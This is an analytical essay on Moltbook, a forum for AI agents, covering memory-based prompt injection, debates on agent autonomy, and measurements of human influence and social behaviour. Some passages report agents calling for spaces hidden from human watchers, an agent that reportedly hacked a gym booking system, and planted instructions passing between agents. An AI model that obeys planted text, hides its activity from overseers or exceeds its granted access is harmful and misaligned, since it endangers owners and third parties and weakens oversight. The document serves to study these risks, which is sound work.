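Three months later, Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposed persistent memory as a fourth element of the trifecta. Planted text otherwise has to work before the session ends, but if the agent has persistent memory, an attacker can spread an instruction over several posts that each look harmless. One post might contain a web address, and another a week later might give a rule about when to send files there. The agent saves both and eventually combines them. According to Palo Alto Networks, OpenClaw makes this easier because it stores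 web text, owners' commands and the output of skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each.

Palo Alto Networks calls memory both a fourth element and an "accelerant". The second term is more accurate, because an agent with the first three elements is vulnerable even without memory, and memory alone doesn't send anything out. Memory lengthens the time between reading a post and acting on it, so an owner who checks the agent right after it visits Moltbook may find nothing wrong.

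### The role-play argument

Many people responded to Moltbook's angrier posts by saying that the agents were only playing a part. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, which the blogger Scott Alexander wrote when the forum was four days old, paraphrases them as comparing it to a tape recorder that repeats "I AM ALIVE". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A language model writes what is likely to come next. On a forum for AIs, it therefore writes what an AI character would post.
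2. So when an agent posts that it resents its owner or plans a revolt, there is no resentment and no plan behind the words.
3. Words with no real plan behind them change nothing outside the forum.
4. Therefore nothing is at stake.

The first step is a reasonable account of how a model works. The pseudonymous researcher Janus goes further with simulator theory, which treats everything an AI does as a form of pretence. The second step depends on what, if anything, goes on inside the model, and Alexander doubts that anyone will ever find out.

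Tools undermine the third step. Alexander points out that when ChatGPT plays a helpful assistant and produces a pasta recipe, the user has a real recipe. An agent that pretends to write a program has still written one if the program runs. A model playing a resentful assistant might likewise write a command to delete its owner's files, because that is what the character would do. If the software runs the command, the files are deleted whether or not there was any real resentment.

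The third step had an exception even without tools, because a person might act on what a bot posted. For example, people bought Truth Terminal's coin, and they could do so whether or not the account believed in its religion.

Even if all this is true, agents may be playing a role that stays on the forum. An agent that posts manifestos there might still prepare its owner's invoices faithfully, and the existence of tools does not refute this. Alexander is unsure. He suspects that if the agents grew more competent, their pretend plotting would become real, but their alignment training, which is supposed to keep a model's behaviour within acceptable limits, ought to prevent that. Either the training will hold once the plots become practical, or it will fail because Moltbook is so unlike the chat windows where it works well.

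According to Platformer, the way bots talk to one another matters even if no agent ever acts, because it may be a clue to how well their values match people's. Platformer says people should settle such questions before bots become conscious or have humanlike desires.

### Alexander's test of causes and effects

Alexander proposes asking two questions whose answers an observer could check, at least in principle, instead of asking whether the agents mean what they write.

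One can test whether an agent's post has real causes and whether it matches what the agent does later. Suppose an agent complains that its owner is making it work on an annoying cryptocurrency site. One can check whether the site exists, and whether the agent complains more when the code has many bugs or the owner keeps changing the requirements. The owner could then tell the agent to make money and let it choose between a crypto site and an online shop. If it is now more likely to choose the shop, Alexander thinks it natural to describe the agent as annoyed by crypto projects and leave the question of inner experience to philosophers.

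An agents' religion would have a real effect if it forbade the use of tools on the Sabbath and this held up their owners' programming projects one day a week. Agents' complaints about losing their memories would also have a real effect if those agents went on to build memory software that other people could use.

He explains why he thinks these questions are enough with the example of a man playing a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. The man constantly asks himself what a real warlord would do, and follows the answers so faithfully that he gathers a horde, robs the bank, defeats the police and overthrows the mayor. By then it makes little difference whether he is really a barbarian or only acting.

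Some posts failed the first question. One agent thanked another for a new way of working and said it used to spend weeks debating how to design software. Alexander nearly took this as a sign that Moltbook was becoming real, until he remembered that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks, so the agent had made up its past.

His verdict in early February 2026 was "not too real yet". The agents were good at starting projects but bad at continuing them. Most projects attracted nobody except the agent that started them, and a few drew one or two offers of help that produced nothing. He blamed the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models of the time, this was about four hours on a set of programming tasks. A person could write a religion's manifesto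 in that time, but building a following would take longer.

He also said that even a small strike by agents would have counted as a real external effect and changed his mind. One agent had proposed that agents switch to free, open-source models for 24 hours on 1 March, and two others had offered to join. A strike like this is a good example because the companies that sell access to models could see it in their usage figures.

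Alexander expected the verdict to become outdated because time horizons were doubling about every five months. At that rate, four hours in February would become 16 hours by December. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so short time horizons are now a weaker explanation for failure.

Later research has partly supported him. *Form Without Function*, from April 2026, found that information seldom left the platform and that agents hardly ever argued with one another. It also found that firm rules in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer guidance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says that agents on Moltbook exchange tools and instructions that "may influence real-world systems". The two papers are compatible, since agents could influence outside systems even if information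 seldom left the platform.

The test relies on public posts, which are a poor place to look for outside effects. A file that changes on an owner's laptop leaves no trace on Moltbook unless the agent posts about it, and in the example of the recommended software version, even the owner would not notice. A lack of visible effects is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Alexander's verdict also rests mainly on long projects, but agents can do harm quickly. An agent with a time horizon of four hours may never complete a large project, but it can still delete a folder or post a password with one command.

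Real effects can also have human causes. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king of Moltbook and received 316,416 upvotes, far more than the number of agents on the site. A coin named after it soon had a nominal value of $4.35 million, a figure Alexander did not believe. Some people presumably bought the coin, so the campaign did affect the outside world. But Alexander was sure that a person had organised it, and he dismissed it as evidence about AI behaviour. An observer therefore has to know who chose an act as well as what effect it had.

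Another objection is that an agent could pass the whole test by playing a consistent role. It might post that it hates crypto sites, save the remark in its memory file, and choose the online shop the next day because it has read its own note. A sceptic would call that staying in character. Alexander could answer that the choice was still real, as it was with the barbarian. That is a good answer for anyone worried about what agents will do, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether an agent can suffer, because the test deliberately leaves that question out.

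### Shared space, tools, or both

Even a real outside effect may be unrelated to the forum. It helps to sort cases by whether the program writes in a space it shares with others and whether it has tools beyond writing there.

| | Can only write | Has tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No shared space** | A chatbot that answers one person | The car purchase, the phone, the gym booking |
| **Shared space** | r/SubredditSimulator, Chirper, Truth Terminal | AI Village, many Moltbook members |

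A risk is new to social networks of agents with tools only if neither a lone agent with tools nor a bot that can only post could cause the same kind of harm.

Platformer mentions a negotiated car purchase in a passage about what thousands of interacting agents had done. But Mason's *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase* describes an agent working alone. Its owner, Aaron Stuyvenberg, told it to look up fair prices on Reddit, contact eight to ten dealers and play their offers against each other. The agent filled in the dealers' contact forms and emailed each of them the competing quotes. When dealers tried to phone, Stuyvenberg and the agent steered them back to email. After three days they had a deal that saved him more than $4,200, and he went to the showroom to sign.

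This case belongs in the "tools only" category because no bot forum played any part in it. Willison linked to the story on 30 January, so the three days of negotiation must have begun by about the 27th, the day before Moltbook opened. The agent had outside effects by sending the emails itself, but the purchase needed a person's signature.

The agent that scrolled through TikTok on its owner's phone posted about it on Moltbook, but its owner had given it control of the phone, so this action also depended on the agent's tools and not on the forum. The forum became relevant afterwards, because the agent's post, which Willison quoted, ended with a link to a setup guide. Another agent might read the guide during a heartbeat and suggest the same setup to its owner, but an agent with web search could find a guide without Moltbook.

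Truth Terminal shared a space with people rather than with other bots, and its posts affected the world because people spent money. The same was true of Shellraiser's coin. Many Moltbook members have tools, but promoting a coin to human buyers required only the ability to post. A bot with an audience can do this alone, so the risk is not new to networks that bring together bots with real tools.

Harm to strangers doesn't require a forum either. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that is said to have removed someone from a waiting list. Data theft through planted text also requires only tools, since it affected ordinary AI assistants long before Moltbook. The same is true of the meeting briefing, because an agent could have picked up the idea from a person's blog.

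Agents need both tools and a shared space to form a chain in which they act on one another's text. The sales manager's agent reads another agent's post about briefings, writes a briefing, and posts about how well it went. A third agent reads that post and does the same. Bots that can only write could pass the idea along but never make a file, while a lone agent could make the file but would have no other agents to pass the idea to. Agents that emailed one another could form the same chain, because a shared mailbox or mailing list is also a shared space.

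Alexander found a small case on Moltbook of a post leading to an action. An agent offered other agents a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done the job and received the money. He was willing to believe it had done this without human help. The product, which belonged to the first agent's owner, was a system for paying AIs to promote things.

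But the combination is older than Moltbook. The false claim about Heifer International in AI Village depended on both a shared record, where agents built on one another's notes, and working email accounts, which they used to send the claim out.

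## Autonomy and the question of who wrote the posts

A Moltbook post can lead to a payment or a deleted file even when the post was a person's idea. Autonomy is the degree to which an agent chose a particular act without a person directing it. It varies from act to act, so an agent can post its owner's dictated text in the morning and its own text at night.

Tools do not make an agent autonomous. An OpenClaw agent with full control of a laptop might post only what its owner types. The bots of r/SubredditSimulator could do nothing except post, but nobody told them what to write each hour.

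### Four ways to produce a post

| What the person does | Who picks the subject | Who writes the words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts while posing as an agent | The person | The person |
| Dictates the text to an agent | The person | The person |
| Sets a theme | The person | The language model |
| Says only "take part" | The language model | The language model |

In Moltbook's first days, a person could post without an agent. Agents post by sending ordinary web requests, and Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* gives an example of a request that a person could send. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Wired reporter Reece Rogers tried posing as a bot, according to BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity*.

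Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared screenshots of a post calling for private spaces where people could not watch the bots. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the post.

Before Moltbook secured its database, an impostor could also post from a real agent's account, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out. A real agent's account may therefore include posts that neither the agent nor its owner wrote.

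Some widely shared posts were never on Moltbook. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quotes him as saying that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that does not exist. The marketers had a motive to write the two posts themselves, though agents may still have written them. Stewart chose the screenshots for their popularity, so they don't show how common fakes were among ordinary posts. The Hans India's *Moltbook’s ‘AI Uprising’ Buzz Debunked* reports that a bot's claim to have locked its owner out of his accounts was based on an old Yahoo screenshot.

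Dictation is harder to catch because a real agent sends the post. The best evidence comes from screenshots that developers and cryptocurrency influencers shared soon after the launch. According to the Daily Dot, the screenshots show that users can tell their agents to say anything.

An owner can also set a theme and leave the writing to the model. The Independent quotes an agent called Fred_OC, which introduced itself with "Here to make money, not philosophy" and said its owner worked in weather derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on the weather. The owner's instructions probably supplied the attitude and the subject, even if he never saw the post. *When Agents Talk* describes such agents as closer to a "programmable persona" than to an independent actor, because people write the files that set their beliefs, tone and posting rules. It adds that some owners specify much less than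 others.

A theme can also come from an agent's work without anyone intending it. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent that reminded an Indonesian family to pray five times a day. When another agent wrote about moving from one language model to another, the prayer agent answered from an Islamic perspective.

At the far end, the owner tells the agent only to take part. Alexander tried this with his own agent, and its comments resembled all the others. His test shows that an agent can produce typical Moltbook text without dictation, but not how many agents did so. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, was not surprised by the science-fiction themes. Huamani (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that Mollick expects an agent told only to "go post something on Moltbook" to write a Reddit-style comment full of AI clichés, because its training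 included both Reddit and stories about AI.

Alexander also argued that people could not have dictated everything on the forum, because comments appeared too quickly for people to have typed them all. A person could still have dictated any single post, and he warned that the most interesting posts might be the ones people had started.

Alexander could not settle even a case with good records. An agent called Emma told a story from "last year", and other agents doubted it because their software was so new. Then a Reddit post from eight months earlier turned up, in which a person told the same story and named the assistant as Emma. Emma may have begun as an older programming agent and kept its history, or the owner may have suggested the story.

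Some critics deny that the posts are autonomous. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Cobus Greyling of the software company Kore.ai, who says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". He is right about the set-up, since a person has to create the agent and send it to the forum. But an owner who installs the Moltbook skill and goes to bed has not directed the particular posts her agent writes overnight. One owner said that his agent had started the forum's lobster religion "while I slept". If so, he did not dictate the post as it was written, though he could have set the theme before going to bed.

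### Owners per agent and the puzzle

People often cite the average of 88 registered agents per owner as evidence that Moltbook was fake. Wiz, which found the figure, concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

A few people can distort that average. Huamani reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, told the Associated Press he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. If those accounts were among the 1.5 million that Wiz counted, the rest average about 29 per owner.

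The ratio is also weak evidence of who wrote the text, though a high ratio points towards automation, since someone with 88 agents is unlikely to be typing for all of them. It matters for judging whether agents agree independently. If one owner gives the same personality file to 88 agents, their agreement is evidence of one person's choice.

In February Moltbook added its arithmetic puzzle to keep people out. The instructions that researchers wrote for their agents in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* explain how to pass it:

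1. When the agent tries to post or comment, the site may return a word problem with stray symbols scattered through the text.
2. The agent removes the symbols and finds two numbers and an operation. A lobster that has 12 shells and finds 3 more, for example, calls for addition.
3. It sends back the answer to two decimal places, here 15.00, within five minutes.
4. After ten failures, the site suspends the account.

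A patient person can do one sum in five minutes, even without an AI's help. The puzzle is therefore a bigger obstacle to people who want to type hundreds of posts than to someone planning a single hoax. It has not kept out organised abuse either. *When Agents Talk* found that people got round the check to run spam campaigns and plant instructions for other agents.

Other developers have proposed stricter tests. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) aims to verify that the respondent is a capable agent, and it cites similar projects, including a guestbook that only AI agents can sign. Even a perfect test of this kind would establish only that an agent handled the post, since an agent posting text dictated by its owner would also pass.

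This uncertainty remains in later research. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the most prolific account wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. The researchers took this as a sign of automation, but they did not check that the accounts they studied were non-human, and they limited their conclusions to text that looked agent-like.

### Li's timing measure

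In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate human influence from agents' own activity by looking at when accounts posted. The revised version, dated 12 February, covers 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The posts were the complete public record, while the comments were about 12% of the total and came disproportionately from busy threads.

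The method depends on OpenClaw's heartbeat timer. An agent that posts when its timer sends it to Moltbook should leave fairly even gaps between posts. A person who prompts an agent does so at odd times and disturbs the pattern. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean. If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 4.2 and 3.8 hours, the mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.04. Dividing by the mean makes an agent that posts every hour comparable with one that posts every day.

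Li used only posts, because agents often comment in response to others, and required at least five posts from each account.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These shares cover 9,838 agents. The other 82% of agents had posted fewer than five times, so Li could not classify them. Li also identified 18,651 owners' accounts on X, roughly one for every three agents in the data. Wiz reported far more agents per owner, but most of the agent accounts it counted had probably never posted.

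From the timing results and the history of six viral themes, Li concluded that the stories that made Moltbook famous were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

### Irregular agents that nobody prompted

An agent whose gaps between posts are 4, 4, 4, 4 and 60 hours has a mean gap of 15.2 hours, a standard deviation of 22.4 hours and a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. Li's method counts this agent as human-influenced. But its owner may have shut her laptop for the weekend and had less to do with its posts than usual.

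An agent's posting can also become irregular because it sometimes has nothing to post. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and posts at random, with probability *p* on each visit. The coefficient is then the square root of 1 − *p*. If *p* is one half, the coefficient is about 0.7, which is in the mixed band. To score below 0.5, the agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

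*Autoreflection* (2026), which examines three early Moltbook agents, makes the same objection in a short note on Li's method and adds other innocent causes of irregular posting. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, wait because the site limited its requests, or stop because its owner ran out of paid tokens. The paper agrees with Li that very regular posting around the clock can prove automation, but it treats irregular posting as weaker evidence that cannot prove a person was writing.

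The busiest accounts support this objection. *Form Without Function* measured the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data, and 99 of them were irregular. Yet their median gaps were below four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Neither a person typing nor a language model composing one reply after another could work that fast, so a script was probably sending text in batches.

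Regular posting is evidence of a timer, but a person may have set up that timer to publish any text, including posts they wrote themselves. Someone can write 20 posts on Sunday and schedule one every four hours, and Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat this way. The agents Li classed as autonomous had a median of 11.3 posts a day, although Moltbook's four-hour rule allows only about six visits, so many of them must have been following another schedule or ignoring the rule.

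### Two versions and one shutdown

In the abstract of the paper's first version, dated 7 February, Li reported that other signs of human involvement agreed with the timing, as hoped. Among the most regular agents, 18.3% had owners with no followers on X, compared with 28.5% among the most irregular. A score for promotional and artificial-sounding content also rose with irregularity, though timing explained only about 3% of its variation.

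In the revised version, with more data and a higher minimum number of posts, the agreement disappeared. Li tested the link between timing and the other signals with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.04 for both content and ownership, and neither result was statistically significant. Li argues that the signals capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be true, but then the other signals don't support the timing measure. Li does report that certain groups of near-identical spam came entirely from accounts with irregular timing, but scripts that post in bursts would produce the same result.

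The main remaining evidence is Moltbook's shutdown. The site closed for about 44 hours after its security flaw was discovered and reopened on 3 February with new keys for every agent. Of the agents that posted in the next six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that human-operated agents had come back first.

However, every agent needed its owner's help to log in again, so an early return shows that the owner was paying attention. But she may have only entered the new key and then let the agent write on its own.

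The shutdown also made returning agents look irregular. Li discarded only gaps shorter than one second, so an agent that posted before and after the closure kept a gap of almost two days in its record. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the full 14 days, apart from the shutdown, would have 73 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of about 1.02. With only 20 ordinary gaps, the coefficient would be about 1.44. Either way, a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced because the site had been closed. Agents that left before the shutdown or joined after it would have no such gap, so the early returners would probably include a higher share of irregular agents even if nobody had prompted any of them.

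The comparison has other problems:

- The 36.9% matches the share of irregular agents in the first version. The revised share is 54.8%, which would make the contrast smaller.
- The exact times in the methods section put the closure at about 68 hours. A closure that long would distort the coefficients even more.
- One passage explains that irregular agents returned first because owners had to log in. Another says that regular agents resumed before people did because they "required no manual reconfiguration".

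The length of the observation period also affects the measured autonomous share. In short windows of a few days, the share was 9.2% around the start of the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% later. The last two are far above the 15.3% for the whole fortnight, partly because interruptions are more likely over a longer period. Li found that extending the study from ten to fourteen days had by itself lowered the share by 4.7 percentage points. The short window does not explain the 9.2% figure, but heavy prompting by excited owners plausibly could.

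Li wrote the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Tracing six viral themes

Li also searched for the earliest post on each of six themes, classified its author by timing, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
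| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this evidence is weak. Li could classify only four of the first authors, and autonomous agents made up 15.3% of the classified population. Four authors picked at random from that population would include no autonomous agent about half the time.

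The first version attributed three themes to irregular accounts, and Complex repeated that count in its coverage. The revised abstract adds a fourth, hostility to humans, although the first account to post on that theme was in the mixed band. Li moved it to the irregular group because these posts became much rarer after the shutdown. Li reasoned that content requiring human effort will fade when people have to log in again.

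But use of "my human", agents' phrase for their owners, also fell almost fourfold. Li attributes this to a disruption of Moltbook's own suggestions, since the skill file that agents download proposes sharing something "you helped your human with today". A steep fall can therefore have causes other than a loss of human prompting. After the initial observation period, 37,130 agents also posted for the first time, and promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28% of the total. If the newcomers mostly wrote about other things, every older theme would make up a smaller share of posts.

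Li's keyword search for consciousness was broad. It included "existence" and "awareness", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered the post too sophisticated for an agent to have written unaided, but language models produce such text easily. Even correctly identifying the first author would explain only how a theme started. Thousands of agents may have repeated it for other reasons, including habits they shared from training.

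### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li has much stronger evidence of bot farming, in which somebody uses many automated accounts to dominate a forum. Four accounts called EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone produced 131,399 comments. That was 32.4% of the comments Li had collected up to 5 February, but only about 3% of all the comments on the site during the 14 days.

Almost all the dated comments from these accounts, 118,199 of them, appeared on 5 February, an average of more than one per second over the day. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The accounts usually chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment would be easy to see. After Moltbook intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

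Li infers that one person controlled all four. The timing makes coordination very likely. However, the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits is evidence against a single operator. A language model could have produced that variety. In that case, a person chose the campaign and a program wrote the words, which is closest to the "sets a theme" row of the table.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, also found that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of widely used templates. A language model writing afresh would rarely repeat a long message word for word, so many of these probably came from scripts or from agents that copied what they had read. Votes were unreliable too, according to the University of Melbourne's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, which describes swarms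 of bots built to push posts up the rankings.

### Asking owners and comparing them with their agents

Researchers have also tried to measure the owner's influence without relying on timing. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compares agents with their owners and finds that owners' behaviour carries over to the agents. It also looked for visible signs of this influence and found that 6.8% of agents' names referred to the owner's X account and 8.3% of their profile descriptions used phrases such as "my human" or "my owner". By another measure, 29% of descriptions followed a set persona format, such as a numbered list of traits.

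The researchers took these signs as evidence that owners had deliberately shaped their agents. The name is fairly good evidence, but the other two signs are weaker because "my human" appears in Moltbook's own instructions and language models often write lists of traits unprompted. *Form Without Function* found that knowing who owned an agent barely helped to predict how it behaved. Both findings could hold if owners influence what their agents write about but have little effect on how often the agents reply or to whom.

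*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed owners, asking them to walk through their agents' latest posts and say whether they had changed the agents' instructions over time. Each owner then gave their agent a set of questions, including what the human had supplied and what the agent had decided for itself, and returned the answers unedited.

An owner can say whether she dictated a post, although she may prefer to credit the agent with clever posts she dictated. The agent's answer is harder to use because it is more text from the same model, based on whatever its files and the current conversation contain. When Alexander questioned his own agent, he noted that this only moves the problem back a step. The record on the owner's machine would be a better check, since it could show whether her message or the heartbeat came just before the post.

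Li's study had no such records, and Li suggests controlled experiments in which researchers know which agents people have prompted. *Behavioral Determinants* already used agents whose prompting was known, because the researchers wrote the instructions and set the timer themselves. Applying Li's measure to agents like these would show how often it mistakes an unprompted agent for a human-influenced one.

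## Emergence: agent societies, religions and private languages

Emergence is a pattern that arises from interaction among agents and that nobody wrote into any agent's instructions. Agents can write posts without a person's help and still add nothing to such a pattern, as when a thousand agents each make up a lobster joke without reading the others' posts.

Several other causes can look like emergence, and an observer who could experiment on the forum would test for each in a different way.

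| Cause | Example | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation of training data | Agents write about robot uprisings because their models learned from science fiction | Run each agent alone, with no posts to read |
| Instructions | Agents write "my human" because Moltbook's file suggests it | Change the file |
| The forum's design | m/general fills up because every new agent joins it | Change the default communities |
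| Emergence | Agents use a word because other agents were using it | Show agents different earlier posts |

Moltbook changed its instruction files six times in the 40 days that *Form Without Function* covers. On 11 and 12 February, new posts rose to 148,897 a day while comments fell below 10,000. After 1 March, a redesigned heartbeat checklist halved daily posts. The paper traces both shifts to the new instructions, but someone who saw only the posts might have concluded that the agents had lost interest in conversation.

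### Regularities shared with human forums

Garcia and colleagues conducted the largest study of whether Moltbook behaves like a human community, collecting its posts and comments from 27 January to 6 October 2026. They applied methods that other researchers had used on Reddit and Twitter. First they removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were only 0.8% of posts but had received about ten million comments, roughly half of the total.

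Activity in the remaining data is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values account for much of the total. For example, if ten agents write 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 8 and 80 comments, the average is ten, but nine of the agents wrote fewer than that and one wrote 80% of the comments.

Comments per post, posts per submolt and subscribers per submolt are all heavy-tailed on Moltbook, as they are on Reddit. Researchers describe the tail with an exponent, α:

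number of posts with *n* comments ∝ *n*^−α

Very long threads are somewhat rarer on Moltbook than on Reddit. Among Moltbook posts with at least 100 comments, the power-law exponent α was 2.22, so a post with 400 comments is about 4.7 times rarer than one with 200. On Reddit, α is between 1.7 and 1.9, and the same doubling makes a post 3.2 to 3.7 times rarer. A power law fits Moltbook's launch weeks well, but a different heavy-tailed curve fits the full eight months better.

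Interest in a post also fades at a similar rate to interest on Twitter. The clearest difference from human behaviour is in the votes:

average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

On Reddit, posts with ten times as many comments have about ten times as many upvotes (an exponent of about 1), but on Moltbook they have only about six times as many.

Something must hold votes back more as threads grow. Agents may upvote less than people do, but that would not explain the exponent. If they gave half as many votes to posts of every size, the totals would halve and the exponent would still be 1. Garcia and colleagues tested four explanations: downvotes, votes that level off before comments do, the author's standing, and arguments that attract replies but not approval. None of them explained the exponent.

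*Form Without Function* attributes this to the heartbeat checklist, which told agents to comment but did not include upvoting as a step until a later version. The exponent stayed below 1 for months after that change, so the early checklist is probably not the whole explanation.

### Replies and reciprocity

A forum can have all these regularities without any conversation. Suppose 100 agents each leave one comment under a popular post and never return. The post has a large audience, and any two commenters are only two steps apart in the network because both replied to the same author, but none of the commenters has received a reply. Holtz found that agents on Moltbook were on average 2.91 steps apart, slightly closer than people on Facebook in the early 2010s, and warned that such closeness is not evidence of social interaction.

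Reciprocity, the share of reply links that run in both directions, is a better measure of exchange. If A and B reply to each other, and C and D each reply to A without getting an answer, two of the four links are returned, so reciprocity is 50%. In *Form Without Function*, 18,855 pairs of agents had replied to each other. These pairs account for 37,710 of the 1,151,825 links, or 3.3%.

Reply depth is the number of steps from a comment back to the original post, so a direct comment has depth 1 and a reply to it has depth 2. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) measured reciprocity and reply depth over nine days and called the result an "illusion of sociality".

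| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Reciprocity | Depth of discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 13,875 | 115,031 | 19.7% | 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 January–5 February | 137,485 | 345,580 | 4.1% | 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post |
| *Form Without Function* | 27 January–9 March | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million | 3.3% | In 85.6% of threads, no comment got a reply |
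| Garcia and colleagues | 27 January–6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | Not reported | Median maximum depth of 3 in threads with at least 25 comments |

The papers compare these figures with reciprocity of 30% to 70% on some human networks and 22% on Twitter. The Twitter figure counts people who follow each other, so it is a poor comparison for replies.

Missing data also lowers measured reciprocity. If a researcher's copy of the forum lacks B's answer to A, the exchange looks one-sided. Zhang and colleagues had 345,580 comments from a period when the site's own count was already above a million, and *Form Without Function* collected only some of the deeper replies. True reciprocity was probably higher than 3% or 4%. Holtz's data had fewer gaps, but his figure is still below the usual human range.

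The 85.6% figure for flat threads also makes the forum look emptier than it was. A thread with one comment can't contain a reply to a comment, and the median thread had only two commenters. Garcia and colleagues found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were completely flat. But depth grew roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1, so a thread with ten times as many comments was only about 1.3 times as deep. Developed conversations on Reddit commonly reach a depth of ten or more, according to Holtz.

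*Form Without Function* found that 91.4% of posters never commented under their own posts, while on Reddit 30% to 40% of posters take part in their own threads.

Some of the other evidence for hollow conversation is weaker. *Form Without Function* argues that first comments, which arrived after a median of 55 seconds, came too quickly for their writers to have read the post. But a language model can read and answer a post in seconds, and many agents were visiting. The checklist quoted in the paper sends each agent back every 30 minutes, so 600 agents would together make 20 visits a minute.

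The paper also reports that comments shared very few words with the posts they answered, with an overlap of 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. It calculates overlap by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two texts. By this measure, a relevant comment of 20 distinct words that shares five with a post of 100 would score only 4.3%.

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares Moltbook more directly with the Taiwanese forum PTT. Gossip about absent third parties was rarer on Moltbook. When an agent judged someone and an early reply agreed, later agents tended not to dispute the judgement, while people on PTT more often continued to disagree.

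### Whether agents change one another

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied whether agents on Moltbook pick up some of their community's habits, as people usually do. They define AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction in an AI-only society, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how the embeddings of agents' posts changed over time.

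To see whether agents learned from votes, they took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. Suppose the popular posts were about cooking and the unpopular ones about share prices. An agent that learned from votes would write more about cooking in its next ten posts and less about share prices. The researchers added up the two movements:

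net progress = movement towards high-scoring posts + movement away from low-scoring posts

The researchers then shuffled the scores at random and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and were almost indistinguishable from the shuffled ones.

Commenting had no visible effect either. The researchers compared up to 20 of an agent's posts from before it commented on another agent's post with up to 20 from afterward. The agent's posts shifted no more toward the meaning of the post it had commented on than toward that of a random post from the same day.

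The researchers also looked for leaders. Each day a handful of agents received far more attention than the rest, but they were not the same agents from day to day. When the researchers asked on the forum who the influential users were, the answers were inconsistent, and some referred to things that did not exist.

The voting test has a weakness. In *Form Without Function*, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" three posts must often have been tied, and agents rarely got feedback they could learn from. An average over many posts can also hide the adoption of a single idea.

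Some evidence points the other way. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that earned upvotes. Astral Codex Ten describes one case in which an agent called Eudaemon_0 took up *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity, from the agent that reminded its owner to pray, and then mentioned it everywhere. Alexander guessed that a messaging app had put the prayer agent's words permanently into Eudaemon_0's input. He had seen no other agent do anything like it.

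If he was right, one agent can influence another strongly when its words stay in the other's input.

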